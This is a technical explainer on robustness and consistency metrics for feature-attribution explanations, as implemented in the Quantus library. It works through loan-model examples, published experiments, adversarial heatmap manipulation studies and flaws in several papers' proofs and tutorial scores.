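| Relative change in the input | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Change in the output | 1 | 0.01 |
| Relative change in the explanation, method A | 0.30 | 0.01 |
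| Relative change in the explanation, method B | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Method A changes its explanation mainly when the output changes, and method B mainly when it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so B looks better on Relative Input Stability (1, against 3 for A) and A looks better on Relative Output Stability (1, against 10 for B). Agarwal and colleagues intend this reversal, which arises entirely because the maximum falls on a different perturbation. Still, none of the three scores measures whether an explanation changes by the right amount. A method that returned the same nonzero explanation for every input would score 0, the best possible result, on all three.

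The output score also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all logits by ten doesn't change any predicted class but divides the score by ten, so comparisons between models are doubtful. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024), which applies the scores to a model that recognises human activities from skeleton data, instead describes the denominator as a change in prediction probability, which is very different for a confident classifier. If the logit in a two-class model falls from 10 to 9, the probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.99988, so the same change in the explanation gets a score almost 13,000 times as high as it would with logits.

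The skeleton model has separate inputs for joints, velocities and bones, so the paper computes Relative Input Stability for each. A single score would mix three kinds of relative change.

### Which layer supplies the representation

Relative Representation Stability requires a choice of hidden layer. In their appendix, Agarwal and colleagues specify the first hidden layer, before its ReLU, for their neural networks. Logistic regression has no hidden layer, so they use the output of the linear layer before the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. The representation and output scores then both use the logits and differ only in whether the change is relative.

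A Quantus tutorial for TensorFlow states that the paper does not specify a layer, overlooking the appendix, and tries three options. It explains the predictions of an EfficientNetV2 classifier for eight photographs with Integrated Gradients and uses five noisy copies of each photograph. The average scores are:

| Layers | Relative Representation Stability |
|---|---|
| All layers | 30 |
| Layers 3, 4 and 5 | 1,682 |
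| The layer `top_conv` | 77,205 |

The attribution method, model and photographs are the same in every row, but the highest score is about 2,600 times the lowest. Each run drew new noise, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. If Quantus joins the values of all selected layers into one vector, adding a layer can only increase the norm in the denominator and so lower the score for the same noise. This would fit the low score for all layers, which is the default setting.

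Two models that compute the same function, and so have the same gradient explanation at every input, can get different scores. Suppose a hidden layer in the worked example computes x₁² and 3x₂, and the output adds them. The perturbation changes the hidden values from (1, 3) to (1.21, 3), a relative change of 0.21, and the gradient scores 0.48. Now suppose the hidden layer computes x₁² + 100 and 3x₂, and the output adds them and subtracts 100. The hidden values change from (101, 3) to (101.21, 3), a relative change of only 0.0021, and the gradient scores 48.

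This makes the score a poor basis for comparing models. Within one model, a user can compare attribution methods on the same layer with the same noise, then repeat the comparison on a second layer to see whether the ranking holds.

### Attributions near zero

Agarwal and colleagues chose relative changes so that the scores would not depend on the units of the explanations. But dividing the change in each feature's attribution by the attribution itself gives features that hardly matter a very large influence on the score, because their attributions are close to zero.

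Suppose the worked example has a third feature, and an explanation changes from (2, 3, 0.001) to (2.2, 3, 0.011). The third feature still has only about 0.2 percent of the total importance, but its relative change is 10, compared with 0.1 for the first feature. With a relative input change of 0.1, Relative Input Stability rises from 1 to about 100. A few background pixels can therefore determine the whole score in a heatmap with 50,176 pixels, many of them near zero.

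An attribution of exactly zero is worse, because the relative change is then undefined. Zero is the correct attribution for age in the lender's model, which ignores age. The constant ε_min does not help, since it only keeps the denominator of the whole ratio from being zero. The Quantus documentation for Relative Input Stability lists a default ε_min of 10⁻⁶ and gives the same formula as the paper, but does not specify how the code handles zeros in e(x). A user can find out by passing an explanation with a single zero to the class's `relative_input_stability_objective` method, which takes the inputs and explanations as arrays. If the code replaced the zero with 10⁻⁶, a change of 0.01 in that feature's attribution would count as a relative change of 10,000.

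Zeros in the input have the opposite effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, a black pixel has the value 0, so even slight noise is a very large relative change. This increases the denominator of Relative Input Stability and makes the explanation look more stable. An object on a black background can therefore get a much better score than the same object on a grey one.

Dividing the change by the norm of the whole original explanation, as MindSpore does, would avoid most of the problems caused by small attributions. In the example with three features, that relative change is 0.056 with or without the third feature. A user could replace only the numerator this way and keep the denominators from Agarwal and colleagues.

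### Why the scores span orders of magnitude

A near-zero numerator or denominator can change a score by a factor of thousands. Two official tutorials show how widely the scores can vary. The Quantus ImageNet tutorial runs all three metrics on 17 photographs, using a ResNet-18 classifier, gradient saliency and five noisy copies of each photograph. It uses the last convolutional layer for the representation score.

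| Score | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Representation Stability | 0.003 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Relative Input Stability | 0.34 | 0.65 | 1.81 |
| Relative Output Stability | 36 | 47 | 60 |

The least stable photograph is different for each metric. The photograph with the highest input score, 1.81, has the median output score. Some of the disagreement may come from using fresh noise and only five copies.

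In the TensorFlow tutorial, the average Relative Input Stability is 869,182 and the average Relative Output Stability is about 78 million. The standard deviation of the eight input scores is 2,458,417, or 2.83 times their average. This is the largest ratio possible for eight non-negative scores, and it occurs only when one score makes up nearly all of the total. One photograph must therefore have scored about 7 million, and the other seven almost nothing by comparison.

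The numerator probably did not cause this outlier. Relative Output Stability has the same numerator, and its standard deviation across the same photographs was only 16 percent of its average. Black pixels could explain the pattern if seven of the photographs contain some and the eighth does not. Because of the outlier, the average is not close to the score of any of the eight photographs.

Logarithms make such scores easier to read. In base 10, scores of 1, 100 and 10,000 become 0, 2 and 4. Their average is 2, which corresponds to a typical score of 100, while the ordinary average of the scores is 3,367. Agarwal and colleagues plot all their results this way. A negative logarithm means a score below 1, and a difference of 1 between two methods means that one is ten times as unstable as the other. A perfect score of 0 has no logarithm, so a program has to drop it or replace it with a small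 number. The median of the original scores avoids this problem and is just as resistant to a single extreme photograph.

### What the experiments found

Agarwal and colleagues tested the three scores on tables about people:

- German Credit, with 1,000 bank clients whom the model classifies as good or bad credit risks
- COMPAS, with 18,876 defendants, where the model predicts bail decisions
- Adult, with 48,842 people, where the model predicts whether income exceeds $50,000 a year

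For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. They compared the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP, with random importance values as a control. They scored each method on 100 test points, using 50 perturbed copies of each point. To make the copies, they added Gaussian noise with a setting of 0.05 to numerical features and replaced a small share of the entries in binary features with random draws.

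No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad had the best representation and output scores, and on average it "outperforms other methods by 12.7%". It is unclear whether this percentage refers to the scores or to their logarithms. This matters because lowering a base-10 logarithm by 12.7 percent, from 4 to 3.49, reduces the score itself to about a third of its value.

SmoothGrad may also have had an advantage. It averaged gradients over noise with the same 0.05 setting used to perturb the inputs, so it had already smoothed out changes of roughly the size tested. A fairer comparison would also use larger and smaller perturbations.

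Median Relative Input Stability was lower than the other two scores for every attribution method. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the strong influence of the input differences and conclude that the representation and output scores better capture the stability of the underlying model. The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the three scores divide by different quantities and there is no reason for them to match. The order also isn't general, since the representation scores are lower than the input scores in the ImageNet tutorial.

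The paper also derives an upper bound on Relative Input Stability:

$$\mathrm{RIS} < \lambda_1 L_1\,\mathrm{RRS}, \qquad \lambda_1=\frac{\|h_1(x)\|}{\|x\|},$$

where RIS and RRS are the input and representation scores, h₁ is the hidden layer and L₁ is its Lipschitz constant. If this held in general, a low representation score would guarantee a low input score for a given model and input. The measured scores stayed below the bound, which was on average 233 percent higher, or more than three times as high.

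However, the proof has two errors. It treats the norm of the feature-by-feature relative changes as the norm of the change divided by the norm of the original, which is generally false. Its last step also inverts a fraction, since the previous line leads to ‖x‖/‖h₁(x)‖. A hidden layer that computes x₁ − 0.99x₂ and 10x₂ violates the bound both as published and with the fraction corrected. At (1, 1), the perturbation (0.1, 0) changes the input by a relative 0.1 and the hidden values by a relative 10, because the first hidden value rises from 0.01 to 0.11. The input score is then 100 times the representation score, while the bound on this factor is about 71 as published and 1.4 with the fraction corrected. Because the bound can fail, a user who needs both scores has to compute both.

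### Consistency: does the same explanation come with the same prediction?

Consistency starts from an explanation, whereas the other robustness metrics start from one input and examine what happens to its explanation. It finds all the inputs in the dataset that share an explanation and measures how often the model predicts the same class for them. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) gives the example of a model that identifies landscapes. If two pictures both get the explanation "contains a zebra", the model should assign them the same landscape, such as savannah.

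For an input x, consistency is

$$m(x)=\Pr\big(\hat y(x')=\hat y(x)\ \big|\ e(x')=e(x)\big),$$

where ŷ is the predicted class and x' is now another real input instead of a perturbed copy. Higher is better, and the maximum is 1. The average over all inputs has a simple interpretation. It is the success rate of someone who sees only an explanation, picks a random input with that explanation and guesses the class predicted for it.

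Importance values are usually decimals with many digits, so two inputs almost never have identical explanations. A user therefore has to make the explanations discrete, or reduce them to a limited number of possible values. The module of Quantus for this purpose has four functions:

| Function | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| `floating_points` | The importance values, rounded to a chosen number of digits |
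| `rank` | The order of the features |
| `sign` | Whether each value is positive or negative |
| `top_n_sign` | The signs of the n most important features |

Each function returns a hash, a number computed from the whole array, so that Quantus can compare two explanations by comparing two numbers.

#### Six loan applicants

As before, the lender approves applicants whose score, twice the income minus the square of the debt, is above zero. Suppose a user keeps only the name of the feature with the largest absolute importance from each explanation.

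| Applicant | Income, debt | Decision | Top feature, Integrated Gradients | Top feature, gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2 | Approve | Income | Debt |
| 2 | 5, 3 | Approve | Income | Debt |
| 3 | 4, 2 | Approve | Income | Debt |
| 4 | 2, 3 | Refuse | Debt | Debt |
| 5 | 1, 2 | Refuse | Debt | Debt |
| 6 | 2, 0.5 | Approve | Income | Income |

In the groups formed with Integrated Gradients, the model approves all four "income" applicants and refuses both "debt" applicants. Every applicant therefore scores 1, and the method's overall score is also 1.

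With gradient saliency, applicants 1 to 5 share the explanation "debt". Applicant 1 has four others in the group, two of whom were also approved, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. Applicants 2 and 3 get the same score. Applicants 4 and 5 were refused, and each matches one of the other four, so they score 1/4 = 0.25. Applicant 6 is the only one with the explanation "income" and scores 0, because the estimate assigns 0 when there is nothing to compare. The average is 2/6, or 0.33.

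Saliency may still have described the lender's model correctly despite the gap. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a gradient determines a function only up to an added constant, so it cannot show whether a score is above or below zero. Integrated Gradients values add up to the score, and here the larger of the two determines the outcome.

Dasgupta and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent. Its values add up to the output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical SHAP values must have the same output. LIME has no such guarantee. In their example, a model predicts one class if two features have the same sign and the other class otherwise. The model assigns the inputs (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) to different classes, but LIME gives both the same explanation, an importance of 0.44 for the second feature and none for the first.

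### When no two explanations match

In the ImageNet tutorial, Quantus runs Consistency with gradient saliency and `top_n_sign`, and all 17 photographs score 0. Higher scores are better, but these zeros probably arose because no two photographs had the same discretised explanation, not because saliency failed completely. If n is 5, there are more than 10²¹ ways to choose the most important pixels in a 224 by 224 heatmap, so a match among 17 photographs would be very unlikely. The output also supports this reading, because the notebook prints the whole number 0 each time, whereas Python would normally print 0.0 after dividing one count by another.

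A score of zero caused by unmatched explanations gives no information about the method. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that no estimate can avoid this problem. They construct two methods that give every input in any finite sample its own explanation. One has a true consistency of 1 and the other 0.5, but the sample looks the same for both.

They also demonstrate it on film reviews. Using a linear model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, they compared four ways of highlighting words as an explanation, on samples of 1,000 reviews:

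| Highlighted words | Estimated consistency |
|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 |
| Words chosen by Anchors, a method that looks for a rule sufficient for the prediction | 0.54 |
| The first word | 0.37 |
| All words | 0.00 |

Highlighting every word has a true consistency of 1, because two reviews with identical words get identical predictions, but it scores 0 because no explanation occurs twice. It therefore scores lower than highlighting the first word, even though the latter has nothing to do with how the model works.

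More data makes the consistency estimate more accurate if the number of possible explanations is limited. In another experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues used decision trees as both the models and the explanations, so the true consistency was 1. Very few inputs were enough for an accurate estimate when a tree had 64 possible explanations, but with 2,048 it took about 4,300 inputs for the estimate to reach 0.9.

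#### The discretisation can decide the ranking

Coarser explanations match more often, but rounding discards some of the information that the metric is meant to test. Dasgupta and colleagues tried several forms of rounding with SHAP and LIME on models called gradient boosted trees. The results below are for Adult and for Heart, a dataset of 303 heart patients:

| What the discretisation keeps | SHAP, Adult | LIME, Adult | SHAP, Heart | LIME, Heart |
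|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two decimal places | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One decimal place | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Signs | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Order of features | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Signs of the top five features | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

On Adult, SHAP scores higher than LIME when the explanations are rounded to one decimal place, but LIME scores higher when they are reduced to signs. On Heart, LIME scores higher when only the signs of the top five features are kept. SHAP's true consistency is 1 in theory, but its estimates range from 0 to 0.95. No form of rounding was best on all six datasets in the paper, and Dasgupta and colleagues recommend trying several.

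For Consistency, Quantus by default takes the absolute values of each explanation and divides them by their maximum before making the explanation discrete. Without minus signs, `sign` can distinguish only zero from nonzero values. If an attribution method gives every feature nonzero importance, all inputs share one explanation, and the score is the chance that two inputs have the same predicted class. Turning off absolute values when using `sign` avoids this problem.

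Consistency also depends on the data. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult test data into two groups with different shares of high earners. Anchors had the highest consistency in one group, at 0.934, and SHAP had the highest in the other, at 0.885. A score from a test set may therefore not hold for the people a lender later uses the model on. Reporting how many inputs had at least one match would let readers distinguish a method with inconsistent explanations from one with unique explanations.

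### Whether Consistency is a robustness metric

Quantus defines robustness in terms of slight perturbations, but Consistency uses none. Two inputs with the same explanation can be completely different, such as two unrelated photographs that both contain a zebra. Dasgupta and colleagues present Consistency and Sufficiency as two measures of faithfulness. Sufficiency measures whether an explanation's reason leads to the same prediction wherever it applies, even for inputs with a different explanation. Hedström and colleagues list Sufficiency under faithfulness but Consistency under robustness. *DISCRET* (2024), which evaluates explanations of estimated treatment effects, reports both as faithfulness metrics.

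Two extreme methods show how much Consistency differs from the other metrics in its category. A method that gives every input the same explanation gets a perfect Max-Sensitivity, but if the model predicts two classes equally often, the method's consistency is about 0.5. A method that gives every input a new random explanation gets a very poor Max-Sensitivity, but if no explanation repeats, its true consistency is 1. The estimated consistency would be 0.

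Consistency has some connection with robustness when the explanations are coarse. If a method's top feature varies at random between similar inputs, the same top feature will often appear for inputs from different classes, and consistency will fall. But a perfectly stable method can score just as badly, as saliency did for the loan applicants, so a low score is not evidence of instability.

The classification also causes a practical problem because the Quantus documentation lists lower scores as better for Consistency, as it does for Relative Input Stability, although the metric's definition implies the opposite. A program that ranks attribution methods by this label would put the least consistent one first. Anyone who averages scores or ranks across the robustness category should leave Consistency out and report it with the faithfulness metrics, where higher is better.

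## What a good robustness score does and does not show

Ghorbani and colleagues describe a case that shows why robustness is worth measuring. A doctor uses a model to classify pathology images and, when the result is malignant, examines or biopsies the part that the explanation highlights. If a second image looks the same and the model also classifies it as malignant, but the explanation highlights a different part, the doctor has no reason to trust either location. Unstable explanations can therefore be useless even when the predictions are right. However, a good robustness score does not show that an explanation is correct, because a stable explanation can still be wrong.

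### Attacks that change the explanation but not the prediction

Ghorbani and colleagues showed that such pairs of images exist. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a small classifier called SqueezeNet labelled correctly, and looked for slight alterations that changed the explanation but not the label. They tested the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal activity for an input with its activity for a reference input. With all three methods, the heatmap for an altered photograph of a trailer truck focused on a cloud above the truck. The model's confidence did not change significantly in these experiments.

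A control experiment moved every pixel up or down at random by 8, about 3 percent of the 0 to 255 range. On average, the explanations before and after shared fewer than 30 percent of their 1,000 most important pixels. A viewer might not notice much difference, because the noise rearranged importance within small areas and left the overall shape of the heatmaps largely intact. Deliberate alterations of the same size disrupted the explanations far more. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

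Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new heatmap in advance. They altered photographs so that the resulting heatmaps resembled those of unrelated photographs. In one example, the heatmap for a picture of a dog resembled the one for a picture of a cat. In another, the heatmap displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated". They ran 100 tests for each of six attribution methods on the VGG-16 network. Every predicted class stayed the same, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. Results were comparable on three other networks and on the CIFAR-10 dataset.

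All these altered images would pass Quantus's check for prediction changes, but random noise would be very unlikely to produce them. A good Max-Sensitivity score is therefore weak evidence that an attribution method can resist deliberate manipulation.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the attacks through the geometry of the model. All the inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient without changing the output. For networks with smooth activation functions, they prove that

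$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0),$$

where h is the gradient rescaled to length 1, λ_max is the strongest curvature in the region and d is the distance between the two inputs along the surface. If the surface is a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.01 turns the gradient by about half a degree. On a circle of radius 0.01, the same step turns it by 57 degrees.

### An explanation that never changes

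In the loan example, suppose an attribution method gives every applicant the explanation (0, 0, 1), which marks age as the only important feature even though the lender's model ignores age. The explanation never changes, so Max-Sensitivity, Avg-Sensitivity and the Local Lipschitz Estimate are all 0, the best possible score. Gradient saliency correctly leaves out age, but its explanation changed by as much as 0.3 in the earlier example.

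An explanation method that does not use the model at all can get a perfect robustness score by returning the same heatmap for every image, with a bright blob in the centre. The heatmap could look convincing, since photographers often put the subject in the middle. Stronger noise, more samples or normalisation would not expose the flaw. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own metric, noting that a constant explanation minimises sensitivity.

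Measuring faithfulness exposes the problem. Yeh and colleagues define infidelity as the average squared error when someone uses the explanation to predict how the model's output will change:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I\cdot e(x)-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here I is the amount subtracted from the input, and lower is better. For the applicant with income 3, debt 2 and age 50, subtracting one unit from each feature in turn gives the following:

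| Feature reduced by 1 | Actual f(x) − f(x − I) | Predicted from the gradient (2, −4, 0) | Predicted from the constant (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Debt | −3 | −4 | 0 |
| Age | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Infidelity | – | 0.33 | 4.67 |

The constant explanation wins on robustness and loses badly on infidelity.

The same conflict can occur between serious methods. In the ImageNet experiment by Yeh and colleagues, ranking the methods by robustness alone would have put Square Removal last, but it had the best infidelity, 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the gradient. The infidelity comparison favoured Square Removal, which minimises the quantity that the experiment measured.

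### Is the method unstable, or the model?

Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude from their attacks that the attribution methods are broken. Saliency measures how the model responds to tiny changes at one input, so after a perturbation it measures the response at a different input. Both heatmaps can be correct, and if they differ sharply, the cause is the network. By contrast, the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so gradient saliency would get a perfect robustness score on it without being a better method.

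Yeh and colleagues construct a small model in which this happens. It has two features, a and b. In some bands of the input space a small change in a alters the output and a small change in b does not, and in the bands between them the reverse is true. With a fixed at 20, two neighbouring inputs lie on either side of a boundary between bands:

| | b = 11.9 | b = 12.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 16 | 16.1 |
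| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Actual rise in output if b rises by 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Rise predicted from the gradient | 0 | 4 |
| Rise predicted from a heavily smoothed gradient, (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 2 |

The gradient changes completely while the output rises by only 0.1, so it would still score poorly on the relative stability score that divides by the change in the output. Yet the gradient is exactly right about the effect of tiny changes at both inputs. It is wrong only about larger changes, for which both features matter about equally.

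A flip at the boundary is a fault in the explanation if the user wants to know which features matter over a wider range, but a user who wants to know what a tiny change would do needs the explanation to flip there.

Yeh and colleagues also prove a link between the two kinds of instability. Let A be the largest average change in the predictions made from an explanation when the input moves slightly. Let B and B' be the corresponding changes in the model's output at x and at x − I. Then the infidelity, at x or somewhere close to it, is at least

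$$\left(\frac{A-B-B'}{2}\right)^2,$$

provided A is larger than B + B'. For the two inputs in the table, A is 4 while B and B' are each 0.1, so the infidelity must reach at least 3.61. The actual value is 4 at both inputs.

This gives robustness scores some value as a warning. An explanation that changes much more than the model does must be a poor guide to the model's response to the changes in I. But when the explanation hardly changes, A is small (0 for the constant explanation), and the formula provides no information about faithfulness.

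### When smoothing helps and when it costs faithfulness

In the table above, smoothing made the gradient both more stable and more accurate. Yeh and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. For an explanation averaged over nearby inputs, max-sensitivity is no higher than the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation at those inputs. For infidelity, they show that

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\text{smoothed})\le\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\times\text{average }\mathrm{INFD}(\text{original}),$$

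again averaging over nearby inputs. C₁ is small when the model responds in much the same way at all these inputs but the explanation's errors are large. C₂ is small when the errors at different inputs point in opposite directions and cancel out. In the example, the gradient predicts a rise that is 2 too low on one side of the boundary and 2 too high on the other, so the errors cancel completely.

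Smoothing is guaranteed to lower this average infidelity only if the fraction is below 1. The paper allows C₁ to be as high as 0.71, but the denominator is positive only when C₁ is below 0.25, so the guarantee applies less widely than the theorem implies. For example, if C₁ is 0.1, C₂ must be below about 0.37.

Yeh and colleagues tested the idea by applying SmoothGrad to several attribution methods. These are some of the results, for explanations multiplied by the input:

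| Dataset and method | Max-sensitivity, before and after smoothing | Infidelity, before and after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.56, 0.28 | 2.38, 1.89 |
| MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.47, 0.26 | 1.88, 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 1.15, 1.15 | 15.99, 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient | 1.16, 0.59 | 0.25, 0.24 |
| ImageNet, guided backpropagation | 1.09, 0.41 | 0.15, 0.15 |

According to the paper's text, both scores improved in every case. To two decimal places, however, sensitivity did not improve for the gradient on CIFAR-10, and infidelity did not improve for guided backpropagation on ImageNet. On ImageNet generally, smoothing made explanations much more stable but hardly more faithful, so a user who saw only the robustness scores would greatly overestimate the improvement.

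When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. Choosing the radius with the best robustness score would therefore smooth the explanations too much.

Smoothing also did not clearly help people in the paper's small user study. Sixteen participants saw images that combined a picture of a bird or frog with a caption, and used an explanation to judge whether the model relied on the picture or the caption. Smoothing reduced the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but participants' accuracy rose only from 47 to 50 percent, or one more correct answer out of 32. Guessing would also achieve 50 percent. Participants reached 88 percent with an explanation designed to have almost no infidelity in this task.

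#### The opposing result

Tan and Tian (2023) reach a less favourable conclusion in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*. They prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model gives robust explanations without any extra step. If a model is not robust, combining it with a kernel, which in effect averages its output over nearby inputs, makes the explanations more robust. But Tan and Tian argue that this can also make the explanations less faithful. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures.

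A smoothed explanation describes a different model from the one that made the prediction. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an input. The result is the gradient of a second model, whose output is the average of the original model's outputs over the same noise. SmoothGrad describes this second model accurately, but the wider the noise, the less that model resembles the original.

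The model with two features shows both effects. At b = 11.9, raising b by 0.05 doesn't change the output. The plain gradient predicts this correctly, while the smoothed gradient predicts a rise of 0.025. If b rises by 4, only the smoothed gradient is right.

The two results are therefore compatible. Smoothing can improve both scores when the explanation varies much more than the model's response to the changes of interest, the explanation's errors cancel out, and the smoothing radius is moderate. It reduces faithfulness when averaging removes variation that affects those responses.

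Other evidence is also mixed. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* warns that averaging explanations over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness, and presents the theorem by Yeh and colleagues as a partial answer. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tests a stabilising procedure called MeTFA. For two attribution methods, ScoreCAM and RISE, MeTFA slightly worsened two standard faithfulness scores, which measure how the model's output changes as the most important pixels are added or removed. It clearly improved the paper's own "robust faithfulness" scores. Scores that build robustness into faithfulness can be expected to favour a stabilised explanation, so the small losses on the standard scores are better evidence of how much stabilising reduces faithfulness.

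#### Making the model smoother

Retraining can make explanations more stable by changing the model instead of the explanation method. Lowering a model's curvature makes its gradient more stable and a better guide to the effect of larger input changes. Yeh and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained MNIST networks and found that both sensitivity and infidelity were lower with adversarial training. Infidelity fell from 1.20 to 0.14 for KernelSHAP and from 0.46 to 0.06 for Square Removal. Part of this fall may reflect scale, because infidelity tends to be lower when a model's output changes less. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023) trained models to keep the ranking of important features stable, and found that their explanations were about as faithful as those of other models, or more so.

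These gains may not carry over to larger datasets. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* found that adversarially trained models had more robust attributions on smaller datasets but not on larger ones. Retraining also produces a new model, so it cannot give a more stable explanation of a decision that a lender has already made with the old one.

### Heatmaps that should move with the object

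Robustness metrics usually reward explanations that stay the same, but some perturbations should change the explanation in a particular way. If e(x) is the explanation for an image x and T is a change to the image, the explanation is invariant when e(T(x)) = e(x) and equivariant when e(T(x)) = T(e(x)). Slightly brightening a photograph should not change the heatmap, but moving a dog 10 pixels to the right should move the heatmap with it.

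Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, tested both properties. They changed the brightness, hue and saturation of ImageNet photographs, for which they expected invariance, and rotated, shifted and scaled them, for which they expected equivariance. In the second case, they applied the same change to the original heatmap before comparing it with the new one. They measured the Pearson correlation over a range of changes and divided the result by a similar measure of how stable the model's probability for the correct class was. A score of 1 means that the explanation was as stable as the prediction. These are some of the scores for one network, ResNet50, on 391 photographs:

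| Attribution method | Brightness | Rotation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Deconvolution | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (EpsilonPlusFlat version) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.01 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Most explanations were less stable than the predictions, especially when the alteration moved the object. Training the network on altered photographs made little difference. The gradient's low scores may overstate its instability, because gradient heatmaps are often grainy. If the grains are slightly out of place after a rotation, a pixel-by-pixel correlation can fall sharply even though both heatmaps highlight the same object.

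Equivariance tests detect the fixed blob, which stays in the centre when the object moves, but they don't detect every method that ignores the model. Guided backpropagation was among the most stable methods in the experiment, but it and deconvolution, a related method, did poorly on a faithfulness test that blacks out the most important pixels and measures how far the probability falls. Tětková and Hansen cite earlier research showing that both methods depend little on the model and partly reconstruct the image. An object's outline moves with the object and survives a change in brightness, whatever the model has learned. The three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation in the study, however, did well on both stability and faithfulness.

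When the input image is shifted, an ordinary pixel-by-pixel comparison in Quantus gives a better score to a heatmap that stays fixed than to one that correctly moves with the object. For a heatmap with one highlighted pixel, the Euclidean distance is 0 if the pixel stays in place and 1.41 if it moves with the object. These results swap if the comparison first shifts the original heatmap by the same amount as the image. A user can write a similarity function that makes this correction and leaves out the edges where the shift has removed part of the picture.

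### Explanations that should change gradually

An image can also change in meaning, for instance when a face without glasses gradually becomes a face with glasses. The explanation should then change too. Huang, Mezzi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Veil of Similarity*, call the property they want "semantic continuity". In their first definition, a larger change in meaning should produce a larger change in the explanation. That assumes the model follows the change correctly, so a later definition uses the model's confidence instead. If p(x) is the model's confidence that image x shows glasses, and x₀ is the starting image, then

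$$p(x_s)>p(x_t)\ \Rightarrow\ D\big(e(x_s),e(x_0)\big)>D\big(e(x_t),e(x_0)\big),$$

where D is a distance between explanations. The second definition is fairer to an attribution method, because a model that fails to notice the glasses gives the explanation no reason to change.

The researchers first used a network that distinguishes triangles from circles. They rotated a triangle, faded shapes into the background and turned a circle into a triangle step by step. They then measured whether the distance between heatmaps rose in the same order as the change to the image. The attribution methods included LIME, Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from a network's later layers, and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and observes the output. The Kendall correlations, with mean squared difference as the distance, were:

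| Change | Grad-CAM | RISE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation (first 30 degrees) | 0.97 | 0.83 | undefined |
| Fading contrast | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Circle to triangle | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

LIME has no score for rotation because its heatmaps did not change. Max-Sensitivity would have given the same heatmaps a perfect score of 0. A test that requires some change therefore does not reward a constant explanation.

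The correlation depends only on the order of the distances, so a heatmap that changed by a tiny amount at each step could score 1. The order can also be right even if the heatmap changes in the wrong place.

In the more realistic experiment, Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 classifier and added glasses to generated faces in 20 steps. They describe Grad-CAM as "undoubtedly" the most continuous method on their measures, but the published results cover only four faces, too few to rank the methods with any confidence. Measured with the same correlation and distance as above, Grad-CAM came first on two faces, and RISE and KernelSHAP on one each. When the researchers judged the heatmaps by eye, they preferred KernelSHAP.

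### A different definition of similar inputs

Kiourti and colleagues try to remove the model's instability from the score with their stricter test of similarity, which limits the change in the predicted class's logit as well as in the input. Their new metric, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the explanation of the original and those of similar inputs:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x)=\mathbb E_{\tilde x}\,\|e(x)-e(\tilde x)\|_2 .$$

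Lower is better. Apart from the choice of similar inputs, this is an average sensitivity without a divisor.

The experiment compares well-trained networks with networks trained for only one or two passes through the data. Their respective accuracies were 99 and 69 percent on MNIST, 84 and 57 percent on CIFAR-10, and 95 and 77 percent on chest X-rays. Kiourti and colleagues report that OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks on each dataset, while an older sensitivity metric did not. On CIFAR-10, the older metric ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the poorly trained one. On the X-rays, it ranked guided backpropagation third for the well-trained network and last for the poorly trained one.

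As the paper defines it, the older metric compares an input with nearby training images, so these changes in rank may not occur with the random noise that Quantus uses. The paper presents the OSR results only in charts, so it is hard to tell how large the differences between methods were.

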